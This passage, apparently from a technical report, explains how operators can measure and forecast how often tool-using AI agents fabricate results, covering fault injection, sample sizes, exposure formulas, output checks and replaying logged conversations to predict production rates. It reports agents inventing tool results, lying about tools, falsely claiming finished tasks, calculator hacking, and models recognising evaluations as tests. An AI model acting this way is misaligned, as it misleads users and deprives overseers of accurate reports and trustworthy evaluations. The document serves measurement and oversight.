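A direct test avoids these calculations because it measures the combined effect of the model, prompt, harness and safeguards. The operator copies the whole agent into a sandbox, where it can't affect customers or live records, then makes its tools fail and counts the fabrications. Kaynar and colleagues build a new directory for every run, with its own files and databases, so changes in one run can't affect the next.

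An injected fault has to enter the system at the same point as a real one. Gupta's injector wraps around each tool and returns either the tool's own response or a fault. If the bank's harness checks payloads against a schema and retries when they don't match, the injector must replace the service's response before that check. Replacing it afterwards would bypass a safeguard that protects the bank's customers, so the test would overestimate the rate.

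The best source of faults is the operator's own record of confirmed failures, and the best source of tasks is a random sample from the logs. Invented accounts and payloads may not resemble the bank's real ones. The injector should also match the real service's behavior on retries, returning the same corrupted balance every time if the real service does.

Each run should contain only one type of failure, since an operator can't easily tell which of several faults led to a fabrication. Mixing faults also hides differences in their effects. In Gupta's tests, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts, 93.75% when they were rate limits (refusals due to too many requests), and 96.25% when faults were mixed. Each condition had only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is four tasks, but mixing faults would hide a larger gap too.

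The operator should also run each task without an injected fault. He and colleagues inject a fault only after the agent has solved the task cleanly, which makes it easier to attribute a later error to the fault. For an exposure estimate, the operator should also keep the tasks that the agent fails, because customers ask for those too. The operator can then use the clean runs to estimate how many wrong answers would have occurred anyway and to measure the clean-call fabrication rate.

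After each run, the operator should confirm from the log that the agent received the faulty payload. He et al. confirmed that the fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs, but an agent with more freedom may avoid the broken tool. Runs in which the agent never encounters the fault don't belong in the denominator.

### How many runs each failure type needs

The number of runs depends on how precise the rate has to be. If the expected rate is p and the operator wants a 95% interval of plus or minus m, the number of independent runs is approximately:

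n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| Expected fabrication rate | Runs for ±5 points | Runs for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 456 |
| 15% | 196 | 1,225 |
| 45% | 380 | 2,377 |

For very low rates, the rule from probe queries is more useful. If the agent never fabricates in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its fabrication rate is about 1%.

These numbers assume that the runs are independent, but questions about the same tool usually aren't. If Sethi and colleagues' 688 questions had been independent, the interval around their 14.10% rate would have been about ±2.6 points. It was actually about ±6.4 points, because the questions came from only 16 fictional systems. The 688 questions therefore estimated the overall rate about as precisely as 115 independent ones would have. An operator who wants more precision should add different tools and tasks before repeating the same ones. A few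 repeats still help show how much an agent's behaviour varies by chance. In 11 of 89 repeated combinations of task and model, He and colleagues found that the agent received the evidence against the false data at a different stage, or not at all.

The operator doesn't need equal precision for every type of failure. Suppose that in every 10,000 calls the bank's service returns one redacted balance and 50 false empty results. If the fabrication rate for redacted balances is wrong by 5 points, the estimate changes by 0.05 fabrications per 10,000 calls. The same error in the rate for empty results changes it by 2.5. The most efficient plan is to make the number of runs for each type proportional to its frequency multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its expected fabrication rate. If p is 45% for redacted balances and 8% for empty results, about 965 of 1,000 runs would go to empty results. The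 other 35 would give only a rough rate for redacted balances, so the bank would need more of those runs if such failures became common or unusually harmful.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer runs if both versions face the same tasks and faults, because differences between tasks then cancel out. Sethi and colleagues tested the OK or FAILED line this way and found 92 improvements and one deterioration, which left little doubt that the line helped, even though the interval around the original 14.10% was wide. The bank could use the same method to check whether a new prompt or model has changed its conditional rate.

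## Combining the parts into an exposure estimate

An operator who knows how often each type of failure occurs, and how often the agent fabricates after it, can combine the two in a spreadsheet. Deciding how far to trust the result is harder, because some of the inputs rest on a few cases and the calculation for a whole task assumes that the task's calls do not affect one another.

### Exposure per call

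Every tool call either returns good data or fails in one of several ways. These outcomes cover every case and do not overlap, so the law of total probability applies. The overall rate is the frequency of each outcome multiplied by the fabrication rate after it, summed over all the outcomes:

e = F × (m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … ) + (1 − F) × g

Here e is the exposure per call and F is the failure frequency. Each m is one failure type's share of all failures, and the matching c is the fabrication rate after that type of failure. The sum in brackets is the conditional fabrication rate for this deployment's failure mix. The last term covers the calls that worked, and g is the clean-call fabrication rate.

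Plausible but wrong values need a separate term in the sum. The agent has little reason to treat them differently from correct values, so g is a reasonable rate to use for them.

The example below uses the rates that Sethi and colleagues measured for gemini-2.5-flash under their deployment prompt. These rates cover all dishonest responses, but only one of the 97 was an unfaithful refusal, so they are very close to fabrication rates. The failure mix is invented.

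| Type of failure | Share of failures (invented) | Fabrication rate (measured) | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 60% | 0.0% | 0.000% |
| Empty result | 25% | 8.1% | 2.035% |
| Needed field missing | 10% | 14.0% | 1.395% |
| Truncated | 3% | 3.5% | 0.105% |
| Corrupted | 1% | 23.3% | 0.233% |
| Redacted | 1% | 45.3% | 0.453% |
| All failures | 100% | | 4.221% |

The conditional rate falls from the published 14.1% to about 4.2%. The benchmark weighted its eight failure types equally, but most failures in this deployment are signalled, and the model never fabricated after a signalled failure. Corrupted and redacted values make up only 2% of the failures but cause 16% of the fabrications.

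A different mix of failures could also raise the rate. If a change in permissions turned nine of every hundred failures from timeouts into redacted values, the conditional rate would double to 8.3% with the same number of failures.

Suppose 5% of all calls fail (this figure is also invented). Failures then lead to fabrication on 0.05 × 4.22% = 0.21% of calls, or about 21 in 10,000. Using the unweighted rate of 14.1%, the operator would have expected about 71 in 10,000.

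The other 95% of calls return good data. If the agent misreports 0.2% of them (an invented figure), they add 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.19%, which brings the total to 0.40% per call. Nearly half of the fabrications in this example therefore come from calls that worked.

### From a call to a task

A task that makes n calls avoids fabrication only if every call does. If each call has the same chance e of ending in fabrication, and the outcome of one call does not affect the others, the chance that all n calls avoid it is (1 − e)ⁿ. The exposure per task is therefore:

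1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Calculation | Per call | Per ten-call task |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only, unweighted rate of 14.1% | 0.71% | 6.8% |
| Failures only, reweighted rate of 4.2% | 0.21% | 2.1% |
| Reweighted rate, plus clean calls | 0.40% | 3.9% |

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At a fabrication rate of 0.40% per call, at least one fabrication becomes more likely than not after about 173 calls. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of calculation only as a baseline, since real errors are often related and agents sometimes recover from them.

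Results reported without a tool call, which Gurram counted, need a separate term. If u is the share of tasks with such a fabrication, the exposure becomes 1 − (1 − u)(1 − e)ⁿ. A hypothetical u of 1% raises the exposure in the example from 3.9% to 4.9%. For simplicity, the rest of the example sets u to zero.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Each measured rate in the first table comes from only 86 questions so, as with probe queries, a measured 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. This uncertainty matters more than usual here because signalled failures are 60% of this deployment's failures. A rate of 3.5% after them would add 2.1 points to the conditional rate, raising it from 4.2% to 6.3%. If timeouts and server errors share one rate, the operator can pool their 172 questions, which lowers the upper limit to about 1.7%.

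The operator's own inputs are uncertain too. Suppose that the bank checked a random sample of 2,000 calls and found 100 failures: 60 signalled, 25 empty, 10 with a missing field, 3 truncated, 1 corrupted and 1 redacted. In a separate check of 2,000 clean calls, it found that the agent had misreported the data 4 times. (All these counts are invented to match the rates above.)

A simulation can carry all of these uncertainties through to the result:

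1. For each frequency and each fabrication rate, draw a plausible value from a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. If k of N cases had the outcome, its parameters are k + 0.5 and N − k + 0.5. The added halves prevent the simulation from treating an observed zero as certain.
2. Put the drawn values into the formula and record the exposure per task.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

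The conditional rate ranges from about 3.1% to 6.9% when only the benchmark rates vary. When all the inputs vary, the exposure per ten-call task ranges from about 2.7% to 7.2%, with a median of about 4.5%. The median is higher than the 3.9% that the formula gives directly because adding a half to the counts affects the smallest ones most.

This range is still too narrow because it treats the benchmark's questions as independent. The bank's 2,000 calls may also be related. If 40 of the 100 failures happened on one afternoon, the sample contains much less information about the usual failure frequency than 2,000 independent calls would. An operator with the individual records can account for this by resampling whole systems and whole days instead of single questions and calls, as Sethi and colleagues did with their systems.

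### Which inputs matter most

To see where more measurement would help, the operator can move one input at a time to the ends of its 95% interval while keeping the others at their best estimates. The table uses the limit of 3.5% for fabrication after signalled failures.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Exposure per ten-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-call fabrication rate | 0.2% | 0.05–0.51% | 2.6–6.8% |
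| Fabrication after empty results | 8.1% | 3.3–16.0% | 3.4–4.9% |
| Redacted values, share of all calls | 0.05% | 0.001–0.28% | 3.7–4.9% |
| Fabrication after signalled failures | 0% | 0–3.5% | 3.9–4.9% |
| Missing fields, share of all calls | 0.5% | 0.24–0.92% | 3.6–4.5% |
| Failure frequency, with the same mix | 5% | 4.1–6.1% | 3.6–4.3% |

The clean-call rate affects the estimate far more than any other input, because it applies to 95% of calls and rests on only four misreports. If the bank checked 20,000 clean calls and found 40 misreports, the range in the first row would shrink to 3.4–4.6%. Rerunning the fabrication benchmark with more questions would reduce the uncertainty much less. The bank found one redacted value in 2,000 calls, so it is unsure how often these occur. The third row shows that this uncertainty affects the estimate nearly as much as uncertainty about how the agent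 handles empty results.

These ranges cover only sampling error. If a benchmark measured the wrong thing for this agent, the resulting error can be larger.

For example, replacing the zero for signalled failures with the rates of 6.1% to 15.3% from Kaynar and colleagues' multi-step tasks would raise the exposure per task to between 5.7% and 8.3%. That probably overstates the effect, because their rates apply to whole runs.

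The exposure estimate also depends on what counts as a fabrication when a tool returns an empty result. Li and colleagues fed the responses of live services back to twelve models. In 94 conversations, the last response contained no rows because the service had not recognised a search term. The models invented a figure in 12% of these conversations. In 41% they told the user that no such records existed, and in 28% they said so without hedging. An operator who counts the unhedged denials as fabrications, and so uses 28% instead of 8.1% for empty results, gets an exposure of 6.3% per task.

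The clean-call rate could be further off than either. The lowest rate among the models Soni tested was about 1%, on questions designed to provoke errors. If the bank's rate were 1% instead of 0.2%, the exposure per ten-call task would be 11%.

### Outages and uneven tasks

The formula for a task assumes that failures are scattered at random, but a database that is down for an hour causes failures in every task that needs it during that hour. In the extreme case, a 5% failure rate would mean that every call fails in 5% of tasks and no calls fail in the rest. The chance of at least one fabrication in an affected task would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0422)¹⁰, or about 35%. Averaged over all tasks, this is about 1.8%, compared with 2.1% when the failures are scattered. With the clean calls included, the exposure is 3.6% instead of 3.9%.

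Both cases produce the same number of fabrications, about 21 per 1,000 tasks after failures. The outage concentrates them, so fewer tasks contain any and more contain several. The share of tasks with a fabrication cannot exceed n × e, which is 4.0% here, however the calls are related. The independence formula gives 3.9%, so for short tasks it is close to the worst case.

The effect of related errors on exposure depends on whether the average error rate per call stays fixed. If that rate is known and fixed, related errors spare some tasks and hit others repeatedly. If one error raises the rate on later calls above the rate that the operator measured, the exposure goes up. The second case is consistent with *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which expects related errors to make reliability fall faster as tasks get longer, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

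Differences between tasks affect the result much as an outage does. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the tasks have an exposure of 0.1% per call and the other half 0.7%, for an average of 0.4%. For ten-call tasks, the result is still 3.9%. For hundred-call tasks, the formula with the average rate gives 33%, but the true share is 30%. Such differences are realistic. When Khanal and colleagues compared tasks that take people under five minutes with tasks that take over two hours, the average partial-completion score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An operator with long tasks should therefore estimate the exposure for each kind of task separately and average the results.

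An operator could try to test for a constant rate by plotting the share of tasks without a fabrication against the number of calls, but a debate about task completion shows how such a plot can mislead. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute that a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would then have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord later concluded that the chance of failure per minute declines as a task goes on, because success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies.

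In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the plot cannot settle the matter, because tasks that each have a constant but different failure rate can produce the same curve. The tasks with high failure rates drop out early and leave the easier ones. Running the same tasks several times gives more information if the runs are independent. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, so Zhao recommends comparing runs from different batches. An operator who repeats tasks to see whether fabrications cluster in some of them would benefit from the same precaution.

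### Errors passed on to later steps

A fabricated value can also become the input to the next call. If the agent invents a customer number and looks it up, the service may return a real balance for the wrong customer. The final answer then matches the last payload, so a grader that checks it only against that payload will mark it correct.

Gurram measured how often one bad input spoils a task by replacing a single argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as another city or another patient. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered call ran without an error, models answered 277 tasks correctly without the change and got 186 of those (67%) wrong with it. It was rare for agents to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. Gurram's harness did not show the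 models which parameters each tool accepts, so other agents may recover more often.

These knock-on errors increase the harm, but they do not raise the share of tasks with at least one fabrication, since the first fabrication already put the task in that group. The share does rise if an earlier mistake that was not a fabrication makes a later fabrication more likely. Wang and colleagues cite several results that suggest this happens, though they caution that difficult tasks may cause both the first error and the later ones. In one coding agent, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit.

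In the example, about 1.8% of calls fail silently without an immediate fabrication. Suppose, for illustration, that each such failure raises the chance of fabrication on every later call in the task from 0.4% to 2%. The exposure per ten-call task then rises from 3.9% to 5.1%. An operator who measures e on whole tasks instead of single lookups has already counted part of this increase, so adding all of it would count that part twice.

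The effect also depends on how often agents recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. With their invented parameters, raising the chance of recovery at each step from zero to 25% increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Their study of 95 failed runs gives some reason for pessimism about recovery. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But the study included only failed runs, so it cannot measure how often agents recover and go on to succeed.

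### Retries

Retries complicate the counting because a log may record one lookup that times out twice as two failed calls. To match the benchmark rates, the operator should treat a call and its retries as one lookup and classify it by the last payload. If the 60 signalled failures in the bank's sample were really 30 lookups, each tried twice, the sample would contain 70 failures in 1,970 lookups. The failure frequency would fall to 3.6% and the conditional rate would rise to 6.0%, but their product would stay at about 0.21%. The product hardly changes because the example assumes no fabrication after signalled failures. If the fabrication rate after those failures were above zero, counting every retry would inflate the estimate. The n in the task formula should also count lookups instead of calls.

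Retrying after a silent failure may not help an agent. In Li and colleagues' study, models had tried a different search term before answering in 11 of the 94 conversations that ended without any rows, and none of these attempts found the missing records. Retrying can also replace one silent failure with another. After two searches for "engineering" returned nothing, one model dropped the filter and received a count of 42,619,384 people across all departments.

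### Fabrications caught before the user sees them

If a check stops a share d of the fabrications that follow a given outcome, the operator multiplies that outcome's term by (1 − d). Each outcome needs its own share. For example, if a check stops half of the fabrications after failed calls but none after clean calls, the exposure per ten-call task falls from 3.9% to 2.9%. Applying the 50% to every outcome would wrongly give 2.0%.

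The errors a check can catch depend on how it works. Kaynar and colleagues' check compares answers with tool outputs, so it can reject an invented balance of $4,182.30, but not `#Zx!!` reported as the balance, because that string appears in the output. If the operator measured the conditional rates with the check on, the rates already include its effect and don't need to be reduced further.

A check can also appear effective because it withholds many answers. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering 33.5% of tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from which answers the monitor withheld. That advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs with a stricter method. An operator should therefore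 report how many correct answers a check blocks as well as the share of fabrications it stops.

The OK or FAILED line that Sethi and colleagues added to their prompts could serve as a simple automated check. At least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46% to 49% of the responses without the line were fabrications. Holding back responses without the line would therefore have stopped about one honest response for every fabrication. The trade-off would probably be worse in ordinary traffic, because most calls return good data and many responses without the line would be correct.

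### A template for reporting the estimate

To judge an exposure estimate, readers need to know how many cases support each input. He et al. describe 44 runs in which an agent relied on a planted error and evidence against the error appeared at some point. In only 17 of those runs did the evidence appear before the agent first used the affected fact, so a claim that agents ignored evidence already in front of them rests on 17 runs, not 44.

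The template below applies the same principle to each part of the calculation. The numbers in the last column are invented, except for the fabrication rates after failures.

| Item | What to state | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Exposure, its unit and a 95% interval | 3.9% of ten-call tasks (2.7–7.2%) |
| Scope | Product, model version, prompt, harness and dates | Bank's account assistant, one week |
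| Definition | Which answers count as fabrication, including "no records" and passed-on corrupted values | As in Sethi and colleagues, plus misreported good data |
| Failure frequency | Failures found, calls checked and how the operator detected silent failures | 100 of 2,000 calls, checked by hand |
| Failure mix | Count of each type, with retries treated consistently | 60 signalled, 25 empty, 10 missing field, 3 truncated, 1 corrupted, 1 redacted |
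| Fabrication after each type | Rate, number of tests, and whether they used the operator's own agent | 0–45.3%, 86 questions per type, a different agent |
| Clean-call fabrication rate | Misreports found and clean calls checked | 4 of 2,000 |
| Results reported without a call | Rate per task | Not measured, set to zero |
| Task length | Distribution of lookups per task | 10 in every task |
| Checks before the answer is sent | Fabrications stopped and correct answers blocked, by type | None |
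| Dependence | Assumption about outages and errors passed on, with an alternative result | Independent calls; 3.6% if outages cause all failures |
| Largest uncertainty | The input that moves the result most, and its range | Clean-call rate: 2.6–6.8% |

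## Forecasting production rates by replaying real conversations

To use the exposure formula, an operator has to separately measure each type of failure, the agent's response to it, and the calls that work. Before switching models, the operator can avoid most of that work by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations from the old model's logs and counting the fabrications. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. They used it to forecast how often three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

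### How the replay works

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
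4. Fix the grading instructions, grade the replies, and record the share that contains each kind of misbehaviour. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare the results with the forecasts.

For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts came from about 200,000 conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 over two weeks, starting a week after its release. GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets.

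Because the sample is random, broken tools should turn up in it about as often as in real use, provided that the replay reproduces them. The estimate of exposure per turn therefore already accounts for how often tools fail, how they fail, and fabrications after clean calls. But the operator gets only a total. If the forecast doubles, someone still has to read the flagged replies to find out whether the new model handles empty results badly or misreports good data.

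The replay also covers only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A new model that invents a customer number in its first reply and relies on it in its third would look better in a replay than in use. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### Scoring a forecast

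The simplest score is the *symmetric multiplicative error*, which divides the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000 turns, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2.

This ratio breaks down when one of the rates is zero. *Jeffreys smoothing* avoids the problem by replacing the raw share K/N, for K cases in N turns, with:

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

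With no cases in 200,000 turns, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the *binomial negative log-likelihood*. If p is the forecast, and K of N real turns contain the misbehaviour, the score per turn is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. For rare behaviours, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor grows in proportion to the real rate, so the penalty for forecasting half the real rate is about 50 times as large when that rate is 250 per 100,000 as when it is 5 per 100,000. The penalty for forecasting double the real rate is about 1.6 times the penalty for forecasting half of it, so an operator who would rather overestimate fabrications than miss them might prefer a different score.

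### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The table shows the forecasts most relevant to fabrication, in cases per 100,000 turns. The last two columns compare the replay's error with the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Real rate | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay's error | Error if no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
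| Falsely claiming to have finished the task | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing tool results, is the closest of these to fabrication. Its rate more than tripled between the two models, to about one turn in 480, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. This is the strongest published evidence that an operator could forecast exposure before release.

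The forecast was much worse for fabricated facts, which are claims the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates they are not. The replay implied that the rate would fall by about half from GPT-5.2's level, but the actual rate rose.

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched the web. Chance can't explain the replay's 21-fold error, because a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases in 200,000 replies, and the replay found only a handful. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have detected it before release. However, they ran that search in retrospect, on one fairly common behaviour.

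OpenAI reports that across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median error was 1.5 and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The forecasts and real rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who reused the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation.

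### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered two main hypotheses before GPT-5.4's release. They predicted that the replay would score better than GPT-5.2's production rates, and better than the curve fitted to the Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard cases. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

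After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors that had favoured the replay. One was in the code for the fitted curve, and the other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the number of categories in which the replay scored better, and the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better.

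| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The first hypothesis failed at every stage. In the corrected analysis, the replay scored slightly worse on average than GPT-5.2's rates. The second hypothesis looks better supported, but Williams and colleagues say the corrected result is not confirmatory, despite a p-value below 0.05. The forecasts registered before release, the only ones an operator could have used to decide whether to release the model, did not clearly beat either alternative.

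The failure of the first hypothesis depends heavily on three behaviours. On the log-likelihood score, the replay's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts. Its loss on calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference, and the other 17 categories together had little effect. The test is therefore weak evidence about replays in general, and it doesn't contradict the accurate forecast for lying about tools.

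Williams and colleagues argue that a replay is most useful when rates change a lot. The replay had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the other nine. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed, and an operator can't know in advance which those will be.

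The evidence on the direction of change is less affected by this problem, because the Challenging Prompts could also have predicted the changes. Over three releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in prohibited content, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. Including small changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

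### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on the conversations it had with users after release.

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves 12 times per 100,000 turns when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, 15 times when replayed on its own, and 30 times in live use (these figures are invented). The last two measurements use the same traffic, so the gap between 15 and 30 comes from the replay environment, an error of a factor of 2. The first two use the same environment, so the gap between 12 and 15 comes from the change in conversations, an error of a factor of 1.25. The two errors multiply to give the full error, a factor of 2.5. They can also run in opposite directions and offset each other, in which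 case a forecast may be accurate by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

Changes in traffic can still make a forecast less accurate. When the researchers tracked misbehaviour rates from week to week, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although an older and wider sample would be less vulnerable to an unusual week. Recent conversations can't reflect a change that hasn't happened yet. If a bank adds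 a loan calculator to its assistant on the day it switches models, no logged conversation will show how customers use it.

An operator can measure the replay environment's error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its live rate. Correcting the new model's forecast by the same factor is unreliable, evidently because the replay doesn't distort every model's behaviour equally. For example, if the replay finds only half of the old model's fabrications, this correction would double the new model's forecast. Applying it to the published figures for prohibited content would have brought four of the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts closer to the real rate and moved four further away. The harassment forecast would have improved most, from 36.5 to about 54, against a real rate of 63.4.

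### Whether the model recognises a replay as a test

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, any forecast would be too low. To measure how easily a model recognises a replay as a test, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to other copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, covering scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, the share ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

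The copies seem to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests to write a file called `solution.py`. In the real conversations they mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The close match between real and simulated conversations is to be expected, since a replay changes only the final reply.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in its written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The rate was 1.2% in tests of cheating and 26.8% in tests of scheming, though it was zero in eight of the 15 scheming tests and 43.7% in one on sabotaging safety evaluations. It was also zero in the tests of coding and mathematical ability, even though the copies had almost always recognised these as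 tests.

Williams and colleagues did not include the fabrication benchmarks in this comparison. The coding and mathematics results suggest that a model can have enough information to recognise a test without showing any sign of considering whether it is one. It is therefore unclear whether recognising the tests lowers the published fabrication rates.

### Reproducing the tools

A replay can keep the words of a conversation fixed, but not the state of the outside world. To find an error in a program, the old model might have read a dozen files, edited two and contacted a server. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the server may return something else. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the new model may make different ones.

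Giving the new model access to live systems would also defeat the purpose of testing before release. If it is inclined to delete data or leak private files, it could do so during the replay. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulating model with four aids:

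- The original conversation, so that an identical call gets the identical result and a similar call gets a plausible variation.
- A copy of the program's files as they stood at the time, on which it can actually run commands.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

For fabrication, the original conversation is the most important of these. Williams and colleagues point out that it lets the simulator reproduce temporary failures, such as a brief service outage, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If the bank's account service returned `#Zx!!` to the old model, the new model needs to receive it too. A replay that queried the repaired service would return a correct balance and remove the opportunity to fabricate. Repeated over thousands of conversations, this would make the forecast fabrication rate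 too low.

To measure realism, GPT-5.4 was shown pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with the simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to its real rates.

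The 49.5% depends on how good the judge is. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was both the model under test and the judge, and it picked the simulated transcript as the real one only 42% of the time. Either the stronger model noticed more flaws, or its behaviour was harder to simulate.

A transcript can also look real but contain the wrong tool results. Suppose a simulator usually returns a plausible balance where the real service would return an empty list. The judge might mistake every transcript for a real one, but the test would miss fabrications that the model makes after empty results. This risk is greatest when the new model words its queries differently from the old one. For example, the real people-search service returned an empty list for `human_resources`. If the old model had always searched for `hr`, the original conversations would contain no evidence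 of this.

Replay is easier for an operator whose agent only looks things up, such as the bank, than for a coding company. When the new model repeats a logged query, the bank could return the recorded payload, including any defects. It could send any new query to a copy of the account service restored to the same date. The bank should report the share of calls that needed the copy, because the replay may miss temporary failures on those calls.

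### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, but by July 2026 it had not compared any of the later ones with outcomes. It says it changed its replay software too much after the GPT-5.5 card to check those forecasts fairly.

In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56 in its April forecast for GPT-5.5. But it found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models, so most of the drop probably reflects a change in measurement. Absolute rates from different versions of a replay therefore aren't reliably comparable.

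For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel out. It forecast about 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task and 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not adjust it for the number of categories, so roughly one unchanged category in ten could appear to have changed. To check the environment, it also compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deception and other misaligned behaviour, and several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

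Fabricated facts are the hardest of these categories to measure. OpenAI forecast an increase in them for GPT-5.5 but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. A bank that strips names and account numbers from its logs before a replay could have the same problem, because the grader might not be able to determine whether a detail in the reply came from the customer.

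OpenAI has also published partial evidence from coding agents. It predicted from a simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one real case, the model wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had information showing this was false.

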